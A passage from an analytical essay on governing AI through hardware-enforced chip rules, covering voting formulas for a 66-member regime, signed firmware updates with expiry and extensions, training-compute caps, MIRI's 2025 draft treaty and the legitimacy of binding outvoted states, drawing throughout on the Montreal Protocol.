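Suppose 66 states and territories join a chip regime and sort themselves by capacity to make chips. Six are chip-rich: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The other 60 are chip-poor, though they include Spain and the UAE as well as Kenya. A change to the rules needs 44 of the 66 votes, including at least four from the chip-rich group and at least 31 from the chip-poor group.

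The change can pass even if both the United States and China vote against it. The other four chip-rich states provide the majority in their class, and 40 chip-poor states bring the total to 44. The losing side is then the United States, China and 20 chip-poor states. The United States and China together have more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures.

This result requires all four of the others to vote yes. If one of them votes no, the class splits three to three, which is not a majority. The United States has influence over all four. It is the main military backer of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and in 2023 it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. So although the rule gives the United States no veto, a proposal it strongly opposed would rarely pass.

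Its ally would have to vote no, however, because if Taiwan abstained, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would outvote the United States and China by three to two. Two thirds of the remaining 65 votes, rounded up, is still 44, so with only three chip-rich votes in favor, the proposal would need 41 chip-poor votes instead of 40.

Requiring a separate chip-poor majority has no effect here, because the chip-poor outnumber the chip-rich by far more than two to one. Any 44 votes include at least 38 from chip-poor states, well over the required 31. These states can defeat a proposal more easily through the overall count, where 23 votes against are enough. If the United States and China found no ally among the chip-rich, they could seek 21 chip-poor votes to block a proposal.

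More members would increase the contrast between the classes. With 187 chip-poor states instead of 60, three chip-rich states could still block a change that the other 190 members supported.

### Weighting votes by compute

If the ozone treaty's 1987 requirement of half of total consumption were applied to compute, the United States could block any change on its own, because the other 65 members together have only 28 per cent of the world's compute. If the United States supported a change, its 72 per cent would meet the requirement, and the change would need only 43 more votes.

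A state with a share *s* of the total can block a change alone if the remaining share, 1 − *s*, is smaller than the share required to pass it. The United States could do this under any requirement above 28 per cent. China, with about 10 per cent, could do it only if the requirement were above 90 per cent, and then any group of states with more than a tenth of the world's compute could also block. The weighted rule therefore cannot easily protect the two rivals equally. The 1987 rule could, because the two largest consumers of CFCs had similar shares.

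Counting compute by owner changes little, since the five largest American companies hold 71 per cent of it, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Weighting votes only among the chip-rich, as the timber agreement does within each class, would not help either, because the American share of that smaller total would be larger.

The founders could make the voting weights less unequal, for example by using the square root of each state's share of compute. If the 64 states other than the United States and China divided the remaining 18 per cent of compute equally, the United States would have about 19 per cent of the weighted votes and China about 7. Neither could then block a change alone. The United States would be giving up a veto, so its negotiators would presumably demand something in return.

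### What chip-poor states might want

In the ozone talks, developing countries mainly wanted time to comply and money to cover the extra cost. A chip-poor state instead lacks access to chips. It may have almost no extra cost to claim, because a ceiling on large training runs forbids something that nobody on its territory can do.

The NZ Herald reports that Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages, rents computing power outside Africa. Its staff do much of their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, a body that coordinates digital policy across the continent, said, "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs." He was talking about Huawei as a possible supplier, but African states could just as well trade their votes for access to GPUs.

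Chip-poor governments could disagree about tightening the rules. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control its infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). A government that bears the risks of systems built elsewhere, and has no other say over them, may welcome a lower ceiling on training, which would also slow the countries furthest ahead.

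A government that hopes to catch up may see the same ceiling as a way to keep it behind. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, justified a $4 billion national AI plan by asking why Brazil should wait for AI from other countries. A lower ceiling might also delay better models that farmers and doctors in poor countries would have used. Rules on the location of chips would divide states differently. They would barely affect a country without data centres, but Malaysia could lose its Chinese customers.

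Later deadlines, the ozone treaty's easiest concession, would work poorly for chips. Suppose a lower ceiling applied to chip-rich states immediately and to chip-poor states ten years later. An American company could avoid the ceiling at home by running its largest training jobs over the internet in a chip-poor country. To prevent this, the delay would have to depend on the user's nationality, which is harder to verify than the chips' location.

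Money is a more practical offer. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a market in permits for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for these runs, and developers would need permits for their share, but fewer if their systems did better in independent safety evaluations. Auctioning the permits would raise revenue, some of which could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

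Recipients of that money might vote for whichever cap raised the most revenue, which would not necessarily be a lower one. If the regulator sold 10 per cent fewer permits, revenue would rise only if the price rose by more than about 11 per cent. Christoph does not say how governments would divide the money. A fund for auditors would not give Qhala any chips.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that states outside the United States and China pool enough compute to have a fallback. It argues that whoever controls the chips can disregard other countries' rules when those rules matter most. A pool would help smaller states bargain, but it would raise another classification question, because twenty chip-poor states with a large shared cluster might count as one chip-rich member, as twenty chip-poor ones, or as both.

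Chip-rich states could also donate accelerators or reserve time on them, but this would be expensive. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, found that chip production had become the main limit on new AI computing capacity and that new factories take years to build. Every accelerator promised to a chip-poor state would be one that a paying customer did not get. Inviting data centres to countries with cheap electricity would cost the chip-rich less, but Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, doubts that it would create many exporters. In his model of 85 countries, production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware is the main expense and costs much the same everywhere. Small problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power.

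The United States is better placed than anyone else to make such offers, and it can make them to one government at a time. It traded access to chips for a promise about Chinese technology in the Emirati deal, and it could trade access for a vote in a later one. China has fewer accelerators to offer. An agreement that promised every chip-poor state a minimum amount of compute would make these private deals less tempting, but only if the promise were hard to withdraw.

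A chip agreement could also copy the ozone treaty's Article 5 safeguard, which temporarily releases countries from limits if they do not receive the promised help. But a state with hardly any accelerators would gain little from a release from limits on their use. A clause that blocked further tightening until the promised compute arrived would help it more.

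## From a vote to a signed chip update

Before a vote among 66 states could change what accelerators do, somebody would have to turn the decision into a file that the chips accept. The most developed procedure for this is Aarne and Petrie's, which is meant for chips with the second, supervising processor that Petrie and colleagues propose.

### Signatures, expiry and extension

In the basic version, a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, control the ruleset together. The chip installs an update only if every approver has signed it, so each has a veto.

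Each update also expires, and a clock on the device stops the accelerator if its owner has not installed a newer one by then. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions expire after about one month instead of three, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly.

Without expiry dates, an owner who disliked a stricter rule could keep the old one. Governments could instead make owners report which version they use, and punish those who don't update. But a state could then wait until the others had installed the new rule, and for a while only its chips could break it.

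Because each update expires, one approver could stop every accelerator by refusing to sign new updates. An approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism in its own chips would lose nothing by refusing. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority of approvers extend the life of the current update. The ozone treaty needs no such step, since its existing limits stay in force when the parties cannot agree on new ones.

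An approver could also abuse extensions by secretly extending the old ruleset for its own data centres after all the approvers have signed a stricter one. If an extension needs a majority, that approver would need accomplices. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would prevent the approver from signing two conflicting versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

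An expired chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This ruleset would let small clusters run anything and let larger ones run models the approvers had already accepted as safe. A political deadlock would then halt new AI development but leave many existing services running. Aarne and Petrie warn that early versions of the technology probably could not support this fallback.

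### Vetoes or a supermajority

The main alternative is a vote in which any *k* of *n* signatures are enough. Aarne and Petrie prefer vetoes because they see no way to guarantee that a ruleset treats states neutrally. A large enough group could sign a rule that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country. The group might do this out of hostility, or to force a leading AI state to share its technology.

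A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs 44 of 66 votes, a state needs 23 votes to block it, because if it held only 22, the other 44 could still pass the change.

Vetoes make the system slow to react to danger. A stricter rule can't take effect until even the approver least worried about AI agrees to it, and each added approver makes a long delay more likely. A state that had found a way around the rules could also refuse to sign the fix and remain the only state able to evade them. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could keep important states out of the agreement.

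They also see some merit in a supermajority, which could restrain a state that was gaining too much power. States might accept one if none knew whether it would someday be outvoted. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so they can guess who the targets would be. This makes the argument from bargaining stronger than the argument from abuse. Founders could limit abuse by restricting what a vote may change, but they would still have to persuade both governments to give up a veto that each has the leverage to demand.

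Smaller states would get little from a system run by a few powers, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states could act together as one approver. If the three approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of the other 64 members that signed whenever a majority of its members agreed, a change would need both powers and 33 of the 64. That is 35 states, compared with 44 under a two-thirds rule, which would not require either power to agree.

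The bloc would gain a working veto, whereas the separate majority of chip-poor states had no effect in the 66-state vote. But Kenya would share this veto with Japan, the Netherlands and 61 other states. The bloc would also need a way to turn its members' votes into one signature, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Two ways to sign a double majority

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of the same series, gives a short program for checking several signatures. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then checks the signatures, ignoring duplicates and any from unknown signers, and accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid ones.

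A double majority would need only a longer version of this program. In the 66-state example, the chip would store the keys of the six chip-rich states in one list and those of the 60 chip-poor states in another. It would install an update with 44 valid signatures, including at least four from the first list and 31 from the second.

Alternatively, a secretariat could count the votes and sign the update itself, much as the ozone treaty's depositary sends out a notice after the parties decide. The chip would then check one signature and receive no information about the vote.

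| | Each state signs | A secretariat signs |
|---|---|---|
| Keys stored on the chip | 66, in two lists | One, or those of a few officials |
| Who counts the votes | The chip | The secretariat |
| Effect of an abstention | Same as a no | None, as in the ozone treaty |
| Secret ballot | Impossible | Possible |
| Keys needed to forge an update | 44, including four from chip-rich states | The secretariat's |
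| Moving a state to the other class | New lists on every chip | A new entry in a register |

Abstentions work differently here than under the ozone rule because a chip can check only the signatures it receives. To count only the votes cast, it would also need the signed no votes, which whoever assembled the file could leave out. The safe solution is to measure the yes votes against the whole membership. If Taiwan abstained, three votes from chip-rich members could still be enough under the ozone rule, but a chip that required four of six signatures would reject the change.

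States would have to vote by signing the update. If they voted first and signed later, each government would have a second chance to refuse, and its legislature might demand a say before it signed. The signature would in effect become a ratification, which the adjustment procedure avoids.

If each state signs updates with its own key, members must trust one another to guard their keys, and trust the factory to install the right list of keys on each chip. A state that lost its key could not vote yes until every chip had a new list. Votes would also be public, which could affect how a government votes if its next shipment of chips depends on an American licence.

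If a secretariat signs, members must trust its staff, its computers and the country that hosts it. Someone who stole the signing key could change the rules without any vote. The members could reduce this risk by dividing the power among, say, five officials from different countries and requiring three signatures. Even so, members would find it hard to rule out that the officials had secretly signed a more lenient version for one state. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving an update was not signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

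Both designs need a separate signature threshold for extending the old ruleset. If a change passes with 44 votes, up to 22 states have lost. If 22 signatures were enough for an extension, those states could keep using the old ruleset, which would amount to opting out, so the threshold must be at least 23. If it were a simple majority of 34, at least 12 of the winners would have to join the losers for an extension to pass. But a higher threshold also makes a shutdown easier to cause, because 33 states could block an extension that needs 34 signatures, while blocking one that needs 23 would take 44 states.

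Extensions should not need class majorities. Otherwise three of the six chip-rich states could refuse an extension and switch off everyone's accelerators.

### Lowering a training ceiling

Suppose the 66 members have capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) and want to cut the cap to a third of that because developers have learned to get more out of the same computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, the lower cap would offset one year of progress.

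An expert panel would first test models trained just below the cap and report on what they can do. A member would then propose the new figure, and the secretariat would send out the legal text with a file for the chips that changes one number in a list of settings. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source, so each government's engineers could build the file themselves and check that its fingerprint matches that of the secretariat's file. This would guard against a file that did more than the text described.

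Diplomats often change terms on the last night of a meeting, so the members might settle on a half instead of a third. The changed file would have a new fingerprint, and governments would have to check it again before signing. This could take hours if only a single number changed, but weeks for new software.

Once 44 states had signed, including four chip-rich ones, the secretariat would publish the update. Owners could install it without connecting their chips to the internet. To enforce it, Petrie and Aarne suggest making each accelerator periodically require a new licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules that may still run. Whoever signs these licences could also shut chips down by refusing to sign, so the members would need to protect that power as carefully as the power to change the rules.

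The chips would then have to count operations. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each second processor keeps a tally of the operations its accelerator has performed. When the accelerator sends data to another, the tally goes with it, so the chips can add up all the operations that may have contributed to a model. A developer could try to cheat by stopping a run at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. To prevent this, the chips could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected it or had first seen it months earlier.

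The new cap would not apply everywhere at once. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the old ruleset remained valid for another three months, the cluster's owner could finish three runs of that size before installing the new one. The members would also have to decide what happens to a run that has already passed the new limit when the update arrives. Letting it finish would encourage developers to start runs before the update, while stopping it would waste weeks of work that was legal when it began.

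An outvoted state could best resist by using chips without the mechanism, and a lower cap makes that easier. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 1,000 H100s for the same 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary buildings. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They also estimate that around a million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

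The members could therefore vote for a cap that the chips would enforce perfectly, but a hidden cluster of older hardware could still exceed it. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if small clusters could run catastrophically dangerous models, governments would have to gather and monitor those clusters too, perhaps at prohibitive cost.

### New numbers and new kinds of rule

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could require fewer signatures for some updates than for others. A change to a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller majority, while a change to the whole system might need a supermajority. This resembles the ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments. Lawyers have to police that boundary in the treaty, but a chip could enforce it automatically. If the founders allowed caps between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, for example, the chip would reject a cap of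 10²⁴ that had only the signatures required for a change within that range.

The founders would probably argue at length about the range. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI, four of which cap the number of operations used in training. One sets the cap at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A range wide enough for all four would let a vote cut the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴, a thousandth of its highest value.

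At the lower end, a new threshold could bring universities under a regime that began with a handful of companies, without any new kind of rule. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft by Scher and colleagues compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Members could also tighten the cap by changing what counts toward it, without changing the number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether such limits should count only a model's initial training, or also later training and everyday use. Counting later training would resemble raising a gas's ozone-depleting potential, which the Montreal Protocol's parties can do by adjustment. Counting everyday use would extend the cap to companies that don't train models, so it would be better treated as an amendment.

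Petrie and Aarne's scheme differs from the ozone treaty in whom an amendment binds. An ozone amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Suppose chip rules worked the same way, and 50 of the 66 members accepted a new rule that chips must report their location, while 16 refused. Each chip would need a way to detect which state's rules applied to it, and owners could move chips to the 16. A single ruleset for everyone would avoid these problems, but a supermajority could then impose an entirely new kind of obligation on a state that never accepted it, as Petrie and Aarne's scheme would allow.

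Petrie and Aarne also note that an update could change who may approve later updates. Without further safeguards, a large enough majority could delete a state's key, and the state's accelerators would still follow rules it could no longer vote on. A founding agreement could require the state's own signature to delete its key, but this would make it impossible to remove a member that had broken the rules.

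### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need monitoring and the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors.

The draft gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes to the limits, and either country can veto them. The head of the technical body may change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. The draft leaves unclear whether either country could veto an emergency change before the thirty days were up, or whether the head could reissue it on day 31.

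Other members have much less influence than members of the ozone treaty do. They may recommend amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. Amendments take effect for everyone once the Council agrees to them. A member that objects can leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.

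Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing to who holds power over AI and arguing that an agreement can respond faster if fewer states must approve changes. They expect the Council might admit other powerful states, although MIRI describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two states. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, the draft has two approvers and no seat for a bloc of smaller states.

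That may be quick when the United States and China agree, but it provides no way to change a cap when they don't. Under the draft, either country can keep a cap unchanged even if every other state considers it dangerous, whereas in the 66-state vote the other members could in principle lower it over both countries' objections.

The draft estimates that sufficiently secure chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, so it mostly relies on inspectors and monitored data centres. It mentions one option that resembles a signed update. New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working, so that the others could disable the chips of a state that left. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work. If manufacturers began now, that would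 be between 2030 and 2034.

Other proposals give different parties the power to change a limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that an international agency agree on limits with the member states, which would then give those limits legal force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development, and the members would raise the cap once developers met them. Raising the cap would be closer to the 2018 HCFC adjustment, which loosened a rule, than to the earlier ones that brought deadlines forward.

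Aarne and Petrie also discuss a design in which rules could only become looser, so that owners need not fear harsher ones later. This design would suit a regime that started with a very strict cap after an accident. But they acknowledge that a cap that cannot fall gets weaker every year as training methods improve.

Much of the recent work is about enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten expressly leave to later research the question of who would govern a control regime. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions updating chip rules through a multilateral, cryptographically secure channel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to rules in hardware is getting countries to adopt them, and that the most obvious objection is to ask why the leading AI states would agree. A voting rule that takes away their veto makes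 that objection harder to answer.

### The pace of a treaty and the pace of AI

The parties to the Montreal Protocol needed at least thirteen months to make the 2018 adjustment binding. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, a cap that takes that long to change is out of date by the time it takes effect. The table shows how much less computation the same ability would need by the end of each procedure.

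| Procedure | Time | Computation needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| A signed update that reaches all chips within three months | 3 months | 1.3 |
| The same, after one month's notice | 4 months | 1.4 |
| The 2018 ozone adjustment | 13 months | 3.3 |
| An ozone proposal that just misses its deadline | about 2 years | 9 |
| The Kigali Amendment, from first proposal to adoption | 7 years | about 2,200 |

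These figures assume a steady historical trend. Scher and colleagues expect AI that automates research to speed up progress further, and wrote in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with a substantial share of their code. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

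A secret project would leave even less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between the United States and China, and examines how much time each would have to act if the other secretly moved ahead. It finds that this period can shrink while the agreement lasts. Any months that members spend on notices and meetings use up part of that time.

Signed updates would replace the ozone treaty's second six-month wait, during which governments prepare to apply the new rule. Experts would still need time to study the evidence, and governments would still need time to bargain. Members could save some of that time by meeting more than once a year or by voting remotely.

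Members could also avoid many votes by scheduling reductions in advance. A chip with a clock could lower its own limit in steps, as the ozone treaty's timetables do. A cap that fell by about 9 per cent a month would fall to a third of its starting level in a year. Members would then vote only to correct the schedule when progress was faster or slower than expected.

For a sudden jump, a chip regime could use the emergency power in the 2025 draft. A technical body would lower the cap within the agreed range, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the members voted to keep it. But this would not work with updates that last three months, because most owners could keep using their current version until the emergency rule had lapsed.

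The chips would have to check for new rules at least every week or two. Petrie and colleagues propose making the interval adjustable so that it could be shortened in a crisis. But the shorter interval would have to arrive in an update, and an owner with two months left on the old interval could ignore that update until the two months ran out. The members would therefore need to choose short intervals from the start and accept that a two-week deadlock over an extension could stop every accelerator they own.

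## Is an outvoted state rightly bound?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never outvoted anyone on an adjustment, so they have never had to defend doing so. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on every party, which would settle the legal question but not whether the majority had treated the outvoted state fairly. A state outvoted on chip rules would need the fairness question answered quickly, because its accelerators could enforce the new rule within months.

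A defender of binding votes can argue from four premises:

1. The state accepted the voting procedure when it joined.
2. The procedure covers only certain changes, which must rest on expert assessment.
3. Each class of states that a change affects can block it.
4. A state that cannot live with the result may leave.

If all four are true, the defender concludes, a decision rightly binds even a state that voted against it.

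The argument depends on all its premises together. Consent alone would not justify unlimited power, for example, and a right to leave means little if the majority can ruin a state before it leaves. The conclusion is about authority, and a decision can have authority without being wise. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, points out that accepting an arbitrator's authority means agreeing to follow the ruling even if it seems mistaken. An outvoted government could likewise call a new limit foolish and still be obliged to comply.

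### Consent to the procedure

A state can consent to a rule or to a way of making rules. Bodansky calls these specific and general consent. In his example, a state may let a court hear one dispute, or accept its jurisdiction over future disputes in advance. A state that ratifies a treaty containing Article 2(9) gives general consent to later adjustments.

A state's general consent to a rule-making process can be a fiction. One theory of customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do, holds that states agreed to the process that creates customs, though not to each custom. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) calls this "consent-once-removed" and rejects it, because no state explicitly agreed to the process, a few European states did most to shape it, and no state can withdraw from it. The Montreal Protocol does better on all three points. Its parties ratified a written procedure,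 developing countries helped to change that procedure in 1990, and any party may leave.

A state may also consent under pressure. In the 1990s developing countries accepted strict intellectual property rules when they joined the World Trade Organization. In Guzman's account, they may have traded stronger patents for better market access, or they may have had no real choice because refusing meant exclusion from the trading system. The ozone treaty's trade bans also pressured states, but they covered only a narrow group of chemicals and products, and the treaty offered money and extra time to comply. Joining was the better choice for most developing countries, but staying out would not have wrecked their economies.

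Refusing a chip agreement could harm a small state more than refusing the Montreal Protocol would. If the few companies that make good accelerators sold them only with the shared ruleset, a state that stayed out would have to buy inferior ones or do without. *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2014) quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who likened most states' consent to that of people upgrading a computer's operating system. A government that had to accept the next update to keep its data centres running would be in almost exactly that position.

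The United States and China could refuse more easily, but would find it harder to know what they were agreeing to. In 1990 a government could list its country's uses of CFCs and estimate the cost of replacing them, but nobody can say how much a leading AI state would lose from a lower cap on training ten years from now.

These doubts could lead a government to demand specific consent to every change. Guzman's main argument against this is that it can block changes that would benefit states as a whole. Suppose a lower cap would cost one state $10 billion and save the other 65 states $30 billion between them. If every state has a veto, the change fails unless the others agree on how to pay the objector at least $10 billion. Each of the 65 would prefer the others to pay, so they may never agree, and the old cap would stay. Guzman adds that hardly anyone thinks other kinds of government need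 unanimity to be legitimate. A national parliament that needed every member's vote would give tiny groups far too much power.

Guzman himself proposes a milder remedy than a binding vote. He wants states to give more weight to the non-binding standards that international bodies and tribunals produce. Such standards would do little to restrain a developer who expected a rival to ignore them, so anyone arguing for binding votes on chip rules has to go further than Guzman does.

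### What the United States agreed to

American law shows how a legislature can consent to changes it has not seen. The Senate approved the Protocol in 1988, and Congress wrote it into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Act defines the Protocol as including "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force", so Congress accepted adjustments in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then writes the regulations that American companies must follow.

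Congress has also withheld consent in advance. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the date forward, the United States would have been bound under the Protocol to make faster cuts that its own law did not let the EPA order.

The leading American case concerns ordinary decisions. *The New International Law Makers* (Wiersema, 2009) describes how treaty bodies adopt many decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by vote, without each state's individual consent or a right to opt out. In March 2004 the ozone parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in 2005, of which 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced. They added that countries should take their existing stocks into account.

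The EPA permitted the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the stocks, which were probably at least as large as the country's allowance. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that this broke the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

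In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against NRDC. It held that decisions by the Protocol's parties "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The Protocol says only that the parties will decide which critical uses to permit, and the court called this an "agreement to agree". The judges imagined a treaty between the United States, Germany and France to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the court reasoned, nobody would think that they had changed American law.

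The judges also noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not started non-compliance proceedings. They inferred that the parties saw the decisions as political commitments. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international-law blog, asked whether the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments.

The ruling does not cover adjustments, since both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, but part of its reasoning could apply to them. The court worried that treating the decisions as law would mean Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or had allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. An adjustment also changes the treaty without either. Defenders of adjustments can answer that Congress named them in the statute and that the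 EPA still has to issue a rule. The court did not have to decide the constitutional question, and Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to stress that the holding was narrow.

A state can owe other states something that its own courts will not enforce. The ozone parties could have taken the United States through the treaty's non-compliance procedure regardless of how the judges in Washington ruled. The case therefore shows that carrying out the obligation may depend on the state's own officials, not that an outvoted state is free to ignore a vote.

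A signed chip update could remove that dependence. Congress could follow the Clean Air Act by defining a chip agreement to include later adjustments. But companies can challenge an EPA regulation in court, whereas an update from an international secretariat would reach American accelerators without any American official issuing a rule. A judge who shared the court's 2006 concerns would have more reason to be concerned here.

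The founders could require each member's regulator to issue the new rule before the update took effect. If a regulator could delay indefinitely, this step would amount to ratification. A deadline after which the update took effect automatically would prevent that. Companies would have some time to go to court, but a judge who ruled against the update might have no power over the people who signed it.

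### Limits and evidence

The ozone parties can adjust only the amounts, timing and weights for substances that a state has already agreed to control. At worst, then, the majority can make an outvoted government stop using a listed chemical sooner than planned. This power is also particular to the ozone treaty. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, observes that the powers of treaty bodies follow no standard pattern. A chip regime would need its own justification for binding outvoted states.

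Expert assessment only partly restricts the ozone parties. Scientists can work out how much ozone a tonne of HCFC-22 destroys, but in 2007 the parties argued about baselines and money, and no panel could tell them who ought to pay. Requiring an assessment does make it harder to use the environment as a pretext, because a majority that wanted to damage one country's industry would need an assessment to support it, and scientists elsewhere could check the measurements.

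Restricting the form of a change would not similarly limit how much an outvoted state could lose under chip rules. AI chips are useful for drug research, banking, weapons design and intelligence work, so a government could not know how much it would eventually lose from a lower training cap, even if members could move the cap only within a fixed range. Exempting military chips would reduce the danger to the outvoted state, but it would also let the most capable states build the systems that the cap was meant to prevent.

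The evidence would also be harder to share. Scientists from many countries can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, but the best evidence about a dangerous AI model comes from testing the model itself, which usually belongs to a company in the United States or China. Experts may disagree about what a test means, since a model that helps a novice with one step in making a weapon may not help anyone finish it. A government could sincerely reject the panel's conclusion, or suspect that a rival wanted the tests to learn its companies' secrets.

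Disagreement alone does not defeat the premise. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica, and people turn to arbitrators because they disagree. But neither side would accept an arbitrator who worked for the other. The premise could hold for chips if experts from rival states tested the same models under the same conditions and published their disagreements along with their conclusions. If the experts could see only what one government chose to show them, an outvoted state would have good reason to reject the result.

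The Security Council can bind every member of the United Nations, but its five permanent members each hold a veto. These great powers accepted binding decisions about other countries' security while keeping control of their own. Guzman cites a 2009 count by Patrik Johansson, who found 477 resolutions under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows binding measures, only 21 of them from the Cold War. With few exceptions, the resolutions were aimed at small, weak or unpopular states.

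Even given that history, a majority might rightly bind a state on a matter of security. A government that freely joined a chip regime, knowing that a lower cap would affect its armed forces, could hardly complain when it did. The security objection is strongest as a prediction that the United States and China would never give the consent that the argument depends on.

### Rivals in the same class

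A class majority protects a government only if enough others in its class share its interests. Developed countries often disagreed about ozone, but none of them gained much by weakening another's refrigerator industry. The United States and China would both belong to the chip-rich class under most definitions of that class, and each would like rules that slow the other down.

Suppose the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea propose a rule that suits Nvidia's chips but would force Huawei to redesign its own. In the 66-state regime, they would need 39 votes from chip-poor states to reach 44, and they would already have five of the six votes in the chip-rich class. China, the sixth member of that class, could not block the rule with its vote. The premise that each affected class can block a change would still be true, but it would not give China a reason to accept the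 result.

The founders could put the two rivals in separate classes, which would in effect give each a veto. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests except underground, has a similar arrangement. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, explain that an amendment can bind members that did not vote for it, but that each of the original parties (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) has a veto. States with no nuclear weapons gave up little by accepting this, since they were unable to carry out the tests that an amendment might restrict.

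Another possibility is to forbid rules that treat chips differently according to who made them, and to let an outvoted state appeal to a tribunal. This would stop the crudest abuses, but not a neutrally worded rule that happened to suit one country's technology. Aarne and Petrie see no way to exclude rules of that kind.

Another objection is that states have equal votes despite their unequal populations. Bodansky notes that conservative critics have long called the UN General Assembly illegitimate because each state has one vote. A majority of states may represent a small part of the world's population, and some of the governments voting are undemocratic. The objection also applies to votes under the Montreal Protocol. In the 66-state regime, 44 members could outvote the United States, China and India, which together have about two fifths of the world's people.

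The members could add a population test, like the one the Council of the EU uses. A change might then need the support of states with half the members' total population, as well as two thirds of the votes. China and India would gain a great deal from this, but the United States would gain very little because it has about 4 per cent of the world's people, despite having 72 per cent of its AI compute. The test also would not help people whose governments do not represent them.

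Equal voting is a weakness, but almost every agreement between governments shares it. States tolerate it in the ozone treaty partly because losing a vote on HCFCs does little harm to each citizen. They would tolerate it less for chips, where the harm could be large and the most powerful member would be unhappy with either equal votes or votes weighted by population.

### The right to leave

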